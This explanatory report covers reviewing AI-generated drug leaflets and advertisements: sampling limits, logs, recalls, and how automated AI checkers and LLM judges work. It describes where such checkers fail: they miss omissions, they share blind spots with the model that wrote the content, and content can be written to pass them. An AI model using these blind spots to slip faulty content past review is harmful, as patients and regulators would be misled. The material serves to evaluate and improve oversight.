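| Variants read, with no fault found | Reviewers' hours | Faulty variants there could still be (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 450 | About 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | About 28 |
| 2,600 | 3,900 | About 10 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | About 4 |

These limits assume that reviewers notice every fault in the variants they read. If they notice only four in five, the limit for a sample of 300 rises from about 100 to about 120.

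Random samples can also miss a fault that affects one small group. If all 40 Somali variants give the wrong dose, a sample of 300 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. A person who reads Somali would find the fault by checking any one of them. The company should therefore review some variants from every language, template and audience, as well as a random sample of the whole batch.

Sampling works best as a test of the production process. If reviewers find a wrong dose, they should stop the whole batch and look for the cause, because correcting one leaflet would leave any others with the same error in use. US law makes the company responsible for every leaflet, so a clean sample is no defence for errors in those nobody read. In the United Kingdom, sampling can't replace the signatory's certificate, which PMCPA's *Clause 8* requires for both promotional and patient education material.

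### Logs, expiry dates and recalls

The remaining remedies limit the damage after release. For personalised content, a log should record the exact words or video, the recipient, the date, the model version, its instructions and its sources, because the company can't rely on running the same request again to recover what it sent.

If a patient is shown a wrong dose, a log lets the company find and warn everyone else who received the same advice, but it doesn't stop patients from reading the error. The log also creates a privacy risk, because a list of people and the drugs they asked about is private health information.

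British companies already have to keep some of these records. Clause 8 of PMCPA's *2024 ABPI Code* (2024) requires them to keep certificates for three years, along with the certified material and information about whom they sent it to, how and when. According to a note in the Code, the UK medicines regulator may ask about an advertisement's content and form with no time limit, so a company that deletes its logs after three years might be unable to answer.

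Shorter expiry periods remove forgotten versions sooner. But if every variant expired after three months and needed a full review to return, the 15,000 hours of review would become 60,000 a year. Even under Britain's two-year recertification rule, one signatory who spent 30 minutes on each of the 10,000 variants would need 5,000 hours every two years, which is more than a full-time job.

In a recall, the company can replace a video on its own server within minutes, but it can't replace a leaflet that a patient has taken home or a copy that a clinic has downloaded. If the company added the gallbladder warning to 98% of the variants, the other 200 would remain in use without it. Printing a web address where patients can check for a newer version would help some of them.

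### Make less, or review differently

Some people in the industry think companies should produce less content. In a 2023 analysis, Veeva advised drug companies to concentrate on fewer materials that sales teams would actually use, although Veeva itself sells review software. "Just because you can create more content doesn't always mean you should", Kara Hansen of the drug company Genentech told Veeva.

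If the company dropped 77% of its variants, reviewing the remaining 2,300 would take 3,450 hours, or just under two person-years. The company would also have fewer pieces to file, update and recall.

Nobody knows in advance which variants people will use. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of a variant's value to patients. Few people need a leaflet in Somali, but those who do may have no other written instructions. If the company cut its least-used variants first, it would probably cut that leaflet.

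Advocates of redesign reply that the review process is out of date. Holah argues that companies built it for lower volumes and more predictable campaigns, and that they now need to decide where automation is appropriate and where a person must review. Basu wants reviewers to spend more time setting the rules for approved claims and less time catching routine errors in finished drafts. According to the Reuters Events account, an AI-written summary of AITHENA's talk, hiring more reviewers only postpones the problem when companies expect to produce three times as much. All three sources have something to sell, and none shows that a redesigned process lets fewer faults reach patients.

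They have a point about the present system. McCully said that nearly 75% of recent UK enforcement cases involved faults that review should have caught. He has a commercial interest in that figure, but the PMCPA's own records also show failures. Nine of the 12 cases most recently listed under its main certification clause included a breach of that clause. Most of these cases began with complaints, so they don't give a failure rate. They do show that reviewers and signatories make mistakes even without 10,000 variants to read, and producing less content would not correct that.

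Delays can also cause harm, because patients may go on reading an old leaflet while the corrected one waits for review. A company that slows all content equally will delay safety updates as much as slogans.

Cutting the number of variants first still has the stronger case, because it needs no new technology and makes every other remedy easier. Before its marketing team generates a variant, the company could require the team to name the people who need it and explain why an existing version won't do. A leaflet in Somali would easily pass, but a fifteenth version of the same headline probably would not. For whatever remains, the company could use modules and risk tiers, give safety updates priority, and release no more each month than its reviewers can check and it can find again in its records.

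## Using AI to check health content

A drug company that can't review 10,000 variants by hand may use software that checks each one and marks possible faults. Several firms sell such tools, and the FDA says it uses AI to look for misleading advertisements. Most of the evidence that automated review works comes from the sellers. Research on similar tools suggests they are much better at finding wrong statements than omissions.

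### How an automated reviewer works

Suppose the maker of the weekly obesity injection runs this draft through a review tool:

"In a year-long trial, adults lost 14% of their body weight on average. Most side effects are mild. Inject once a week, at any time of day."

A generated photograph beside the text shows a woman pressing the injector against her sleeve. The draft leaves out the label's warning about inflammation of the pancreas.

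The tool first uses a language model to split the text into claims, which requires judging what counts as one. The model would almost certainly extract the 14%, but it might miss "at any time of day", which the label also has to support.

The tool then looks for a passage in the label or a trial report that matches each claim. Ordinary software can confirm that a cited page exists and that "14%" appears on it, but checking whether the passage supports the claim requires a model. For example, the number could match while the claim omits that everyone in the trial also followed a diet, which readers need to know. Datapharm's *Webinar summary* describes a British tool, Siguru AI, that looks for missing qualifiers and limits on which patients a claim covers. It takes the current product information directly from emc, an online library of UK medicine information, which should prevent checks against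 an outdated copy.

The tool next checks the required risk text. If the company has stored the exact wording of the pancreas warning, a simple text comparison will show that it is missing. This is probably the tool's most dependable check, but it works only for wording that somebody has listed. If writers may paraphrase the warning, a model has to judge whether "stomach problems" is an adequate substitute.

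Software can measure type size, contrast and how long a caption stays on screen. Assessing what a picture implies, such as that patients may inject through clothing, requires a model that can process images. Formatting may also fail to reach the model. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Jason Cober, the former OPDP project manager, asked ChatGPT and Claude to evaluate an FDA warning letter, and neither detected that some of the text was underlined for emphasis. A review tool with the same weakness could fail to flag a leaflet that prints its benefits in bold and its risks in pale grey.

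Finally, the tool lists what it flagged, ideally with a reason and a source for each item, and sends the list to a person. causaLens' *MLR Review Digital Worker*, a seller's account of one such product, describes much the same steps and presents the tool as a first pass before human review.

| Step | Fixed rule | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Find every number and drug name | Decide which sentences make a claim |
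| Match claims to evidence | Confirm that the cited page exists and contains the number | Decide whether the passage supports the claim |
| Check risk text | Compare the draft with stored wording | Decide whether a paraphrase is adequate |
| Check images and layout | Measure type size, contrast and timing | Decide what a picture implies |
| Flag faults | Flag anything that breaks a listed rule | Decide how serious other faults are |

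Veeva surveyed drug company staff about what they would like AI to check before review, and their answers fell into 11 groups. Some of these checks don't need AI, such as confirming that every form field is complete or that a piece has not expired. Others, such as checking tone and fair balance, depend heavily on judgement. A company could sensibly automate the checks that don't need AI first, because they are easy to test and produce the same result every time.

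### The comparison with human reviewers

At a pharmaceutical conference in 2026, the co-founders of AITHENA, which sells automated review, presented figures comparing AI with human reviewers. According to Reuters Events, the AI system found about 95% of errors on average and the human reviewers found about 70%. At worst, the AI found 91% and the humans 37%. However, a larger share of the items the humans flagged were real errors.

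AITHENA ran the comparison itself and does not appear to have published a paper on it. The conference account, an AI-written summary, describes it as a controlled study but omits the number of reviewers, the materials they read, the kinds of error, the AI model and any figure for precision. The speakers also said that people get the best results when they use AI, but the account includes no figures to support this.

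The 37% is particularly hard to interpret without a sample size. Suppose human reviewers find 70% of errors, never get tired, and face eight errors a day. On any given day, a reviewer has about a 6% chance of finding three or fewer, or at most 37.5%. If the study covered 20 such days of work, the chance of at least one result that low would be about 70%. AITHENA's worst figure may therefore reflect chance in a small test rather than fatigue, which is the summary's explanation.

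AITHENA's figures are a good reason for a company to test a tool on its own material, but they are too poorly documented to predict how many faults the tool would miss.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a tool does find 95% of faulty assets and passes 80% of sound ones. The 80% is an assumption, since AITHENA's account gives no figure from which to calculate it. A company runs 1,000 assets through the tool, 100 of them faulty.

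The tool flags 95 of the 100 faulty assets. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 sound ones (20%). Reviewers therefore receive 275 flagged assets, of which only about one in three is faulty.

The proportion depends heavily on how many assets were faulty to begin with.

| Faulty assets in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 285 | 15 | 140 | 67% |
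| 100 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 35% |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

As a company's drafts improve, the same tool will seem to get worse because a larger share of its alarms will be false. If 20 of 1,000 assets were faulty, reviewers would dismiss about ten false alarms for every real fault they found.

The tool's benefit also depends on how well reviewers check the assets it flags. If three reviewers spend 30 minutes each on an asset, reading all 1,000 takes 1,500 hours and reading only the 275 flagged ones takes about 410. But if the reviewers recognise just 70% of the faults in the assets they read, they will find about 67 of the 100 faults by reading the flagged assets, compared with 70 by reading everything. They should recognise more when a flag points to the right sentence, and at 90% they would find about 86.

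The company would miss the fewest faulty assets by having people read everything and using the tool as a second reader. If the tool and the reviewers missed faults independently of each other, and nobody dismissed a correct flag, one or two of the 100 faulty assets would get through (5% of 30%). This saves no reading time, so it does little for a company that bought the tool because it had too much to read.

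### What sellers claim about time

Reuters Events' *Break the approval bottleneck with AI accelerated content activation*, another AI-written summary, covers an earlier talk by AITHENA's founders. They reported that early pilots cut total review time by 90% on average, or about 75 hours per asset. They also estimated a 61% saving on technical review (linking claims to references). They said the tool had handled documents with more than 100 or even 200 claims.

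Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The founders said that approval takes 15 days on average and that review takes half of that, or seven and a half days, yet the claimed saving is just over nine days of review. The pilots may have used unusually slow assets, but there is no mention of this in the account. At the later conference, the same 75-hour saving was described as "up to 90%", which is a weaker claim than an average.

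AITHENA's explanation of the saving is more useful than the percentage. Its co-founder Hank Du said that content spends much of its time waiting for someone to pick it up, and that an AI review can start at once. This is surely true of the AI review, but a leaflet that still needs a medical reviewer will still have to wait for one. The company can remove that wait only by dropping a human reading or making it much shorter, and it would then need to know how many faults the tool misses.

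Other evidence for these tools is no stronger. According to the firm IntuitionLabs, Veeva itself says that results from using AI in MLR review are still emerging. The pharmaphorum article by Abhi Basu repeats a McKinsey figure of 50% to 65% for time saved by AI-enabled automation and redesigned work, but it applies to regulatory submissions, not promotional review.

Surveys show that the industry is divided. In Veeva (2025), 52% of the 94 respondents had no concerns about AI in promotional approval. Klick Health's *65 Percent of Pharma Marketers Distrust AI for Creating Regulatory Compliance Submissions* reports much less trust, though for a somewhat different task. Neither survey measures whether the tools work, and each has results that suit its sponsor, since Veeva sells AI for review and Klick sells a tool that it promotes as easier to audit than others.

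A study of a related task gives some idea of how much AI can help a human checker. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025), ten experienced reviewers looked for problems in clinical trial data. With an AI tool, their error rate fell from 54.67% to 8.48% and they worked about six times as fast. The researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

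*Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* found a much smaller benefit when people copied results from published studies. Accuracy was 91.0% with AI help and 89.0% without it, and the rates of major errors were 2.5% and 2.7%. AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most common error with or without AI, which is discouraging for a company hoping that AI will catch the warnings its reviewers overlook.

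### Why missing information is harder to detect

The best test of this weakness used clinical notes. Some doctors use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note for the patient's record. A second model, called a judge, can then compare the note with the transcript and report problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these judges detect different kinds of error.

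The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single planted error. They removed the main statement of a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. They then tested how often each of eight judge designs scored the faulty note below the sound one. A judge that guessed at random would do so half the time.

The judges picked out the faulty note 79% to 94% of the time when it had added or altered content, depending on the design, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had omissions. When a judge checked one note on its own, as it would in real use, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones.

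Fox and colleagues argue that the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to examine. They tried rewording the request, taking votes among several answers, and using software to improve the prompt. These changes affected how many notes the models flagged, but did not make the models usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

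Splitting the task into smaller questions did help. The model first listed the facts the transcript established, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The researchers tried this in two forms.

| Method | Notes with omissions that it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The whole procedure in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even at the better detection rate, most omissions go unnoticed. If all 100 faulty assets in the earlier example had omissions, and the one-prompt method worked as it did on clinical notes, it would catch about 37 and miss about 63. It would also raise about 56 false alarms.

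Both methods failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. A leaflet could easily have this fault. Its list of side effects might mention inflammation of the pancreas, while its section on when to call a doctor omits severe stomach pain. A check for the word "pancreas" would pass the leaflet, even though it doesn't tell patients with severe stomach pain to call a doctor.

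Drug leaflets may be easier to review, because the label contains a stable list of warnings. People can turn those warnings into questions once, and the model can then use the same questions to check every variant. A question such as "Does the leaflet tell patients to call a doctor at once about severe stomach pain?" gives the model something definite to look for. Fox and colleagues did not test leaflets, so a company would have to measure the benefit itself. If people left a warning out of the questions, it would also go unchecked in all 10,000 variants.

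Fox and colleagues had hoped to use clinicians' own notes as the standard for a correct note, but all 98 notes they audited had a material discrepancy with the transcript. A drug company testing a tool could run into the same problem if it assumes its approved leaflets are correct. If the tool found a real omission in one, the company would record it as a false alarm.

Human reviewers may fill part of this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. A company could therefore rely more on the tool to check numbers and references, and have people focus on what a leaflet leaves out.

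### Rating a video without seeing it

Taskin and Yilmaz Ak had ChatGPT-5 rate 40 anaesthesia videos that two anaesthesiologists had scored. It ranked the videos much as they did, with correlations of 0.90 for DISCERN, 0.79 for overall quality and 0.77 for a tool that checks authorship, sources and dates (1 would mean identical rankings).

However, the researchers gave ChatGPT-5 each video's transcript and details such as the title and the numbers of views and likes, but not the video itself. The model could not have detected an error such as a clip of an arm vaccination shown during a correct explanation of how to inject into the abdomen. Taskin and Yilmaz Ak acknowledge this limit and recommend the model only as an aid to expert review.

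Correlation is also a limited test of agreement because it compares rankings. If ChatGPT-5 had scored every video ten points too high on DISCERN, the correlation would have been just as high. A hospital using a pass mark would then have approved videos that the experts would have failed. The model also rated each video only once, so the study doesn't show whether it would give the same score twice.

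Some models can process the video itself. *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o in Video-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* compared GPT-4o's assessments of recorded CPR performances with separate assessments by seven certified instructors. As the title indicates, the people and the model tended to make different mistakes, which is what a company wants from a second reader. But those recordings showed real people, and a tool for generated video would also have to detect an instrument that doesn't exist or a needle that never touches the skin.

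### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A company might use the same language model, or two closely related ones, to write its leaflets and to check them. If the model fails to distinguish "a heart attack" from "another heart attack" when it rewrites a claim, it may fail again when it compares the claim with the label. Basu uses "semantic drift" for restatements that alter a claim without obviously contradicting it. These are the errors that a checker built on the same model seems most likely to miss.

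Suppose the AI that writes health content and the AI that checks it share a misunderstanding that accounts for 20 of 100 faulty pieces. Even if the checker catches 95% of the other 80, it finds 76 and misses 24, including all 20 from the misunderstanding. Testing the checker on errors planted by people would not reveal the problem, because people would plant errors that the checker can recognise.

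Using a different model for the check should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the two models' errors will be independent. In the cardiology guideline study, a second AI judge missed two of the five errors that experts found.

If the writing tool and the checking tool both use the same old label, the checker will accept an out-of-date dose. The company can prevent this by giving the checker its own current copy of the label. It should also keep marketing material away from the checker, since advertisements can sway a model's drug recommendations. A fixed rule that requires the stored pancreas warning is also useful because it does not depend on how any model reads the leaflet.

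### When reviewers come to rely on the tool

In the example with 100 faulty assets, the tool passes 725 assets, of which only five are faulty. A reviewer who reads them all will find about one faulty asset in every 145. After a few weeks, the reviewer will probably start to skim them, although they include every fault the tool missed.

About two flags in three are false alarms, so reviewers get used to dismissing flags and may dismiss a correct one. A fluent explanation of a wrong flag may also persuade a reviewer to change a sentence that was right.

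One way to reduce this influence is to hide the tool's findings until the reviewer has reached a decision. Reuters Events describes this approach at Signant Health, which uses AI to screen recordings of interviews with patients in clinical trials. Reviewers assess the flagged sessions without knowing what the software found. Because they still know that each session was flagged, a drug company adopting this approach could improve it by mixing in some materials that the tool had passed.

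A company could also add known faults to some of the materials the tool has passed and record how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 70% before the company bought the tool and 40% a year later, the reviewers would be relying on the tool too much. The added faults should include omissions, and someone must correct them all before release.

### Who is responsible for a miss

Buying a tool does not transfer responsibility from a US drug company or a British signatory to the tool's seller. AITHENA takes the same view of its own product. Du told the conference that accountability "sits squarely" with the person who signs off the content.

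That arrangement works only if the signatory has enough time and information to disagree with the tool. Veeva's *Ethos* promotes "exception-based" review, in which AI identifies the tasks that need human expertise and automates the rest. A British signatory who looked only at the exceptions would be certifying the remaining material without having examined it. A US company could legally release that material without a human reading it. In California, however, a provider's review removes a hospital's need to include an AI notice, and an automated check could not replace that review.

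Anyone who uses such a tool should record each flag, who dismissed it and why. The record helps to trace how a fault got through, but it could also be evidence in court that someone ignored a correct warning.

Automation may also leave companies with fewer people qualified to take responsibility. William McCully, AITHENA's other co-founder, said that signatories first gain experience as reviewers. If software takes over the junior reviewers' work, companies will need another way to teach people to recognise a misleading leaflet. McCully expects roles to shift towards managing AI and making difficult decisions about risk, but people may find those decisions harder if they have never done the routine checking.

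### How the FDA uses AI on advertisements

In September 2025, the FDA announced that it was already using AI and other tools to "proactively surveil and review drug ads". It did not describe its methods. Mondaq's *HHS and FDA attempt to crackdown on deceptive DTC Rx drug advertising* notes that the agency did not explain how the new tools differed from its existing monitoring. Latham & Watkins suggested that AI could make up for staff losses at the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion but might lead to more factual errors in enforcement letters.

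The FDA has an internal language model tool called Elsa, which staff use for tasks such as summarising documents. Little more was known about its use by the spring of 2026. According to Eglovitch, Cober told a conference that March, "We don't know how they are using Elsa", and advised companies to ask the agency directly.

Two months later, FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with untitled letters and warning letters about promotional material, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026). FDA officials had previously said the agency did not use AI for enforcement communications. It is still unclear whether AI only finds advertisements for staff to examine or also helps write the objections.

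The FDA does not appear to have published accuracy figures for its tools that evaluate advertisements. Officials reported 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction, the blacking out of confidential information before the agency releases documents, but that figure does not measure how well the agency's AI detects misleading advertisements.

The officials also described limits that would matter for drug promotion. One explained that AI does not judge the quality of scientific evidence, so it may count papers for and against a conclusion without considering which studies were better. Its answers can also vary from one query to the next. Another official said AI introduces its own bias into enforcement communications, as human reviewers do. Turow advises companies to check the FDA's letters for errors and signs of AI analysis that no person reviewed.

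Readers can't work out how accurate the FDA's AI is from the agency's letters, because they don't show which violations a tool found and they leave out the false alarms that staff rejected and the misleading advertisements that nobody noticed. The agency could estimate the tool's accuracy by testing it on a random sample of filed advertisements that experienced OPDP staff had judged without its help. Turow reports that the FDA already has a system for checking language model output against its own data, so such a test should be feasible.

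Better detection might not lead to many more letters. Suppose companies filed 10,000 pieces, 10% of them broke the rules, and the FDA's tool had the error rates from the earlier example. The tool would flag 2,750 pieces. OPDP posted 20 letters in the first half of 2026, so staff would have to ignore nearly all the flags or find a much faster way to act on them.

The future of the programme is also uncertain. By July 2026, Makary and two of the officials who led the agency's AI work had left, according to BioPharma Dive's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026). The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, did not believe the agency used Elsa for final decisions, but said the agency was still not open enough about its use of AI. Anyone following the subject now also has to search for "Super Intelligence",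 which federal agencies have begun to write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order, as the FDA (2026) explains on its website.

Companies have begun to prepare for automated scrutiny. Turow recommends that they run submissions through AI before filing them, so they can correct what the FDA's tools are likely to flag. This should remove some careless errors. But companies may also learn to write advertisements that pass the software and are no fairer to patients. If the company's tool and the FDA's are both poor at detecting omissions, an advertisement that leaves out a serious risk could pass both.
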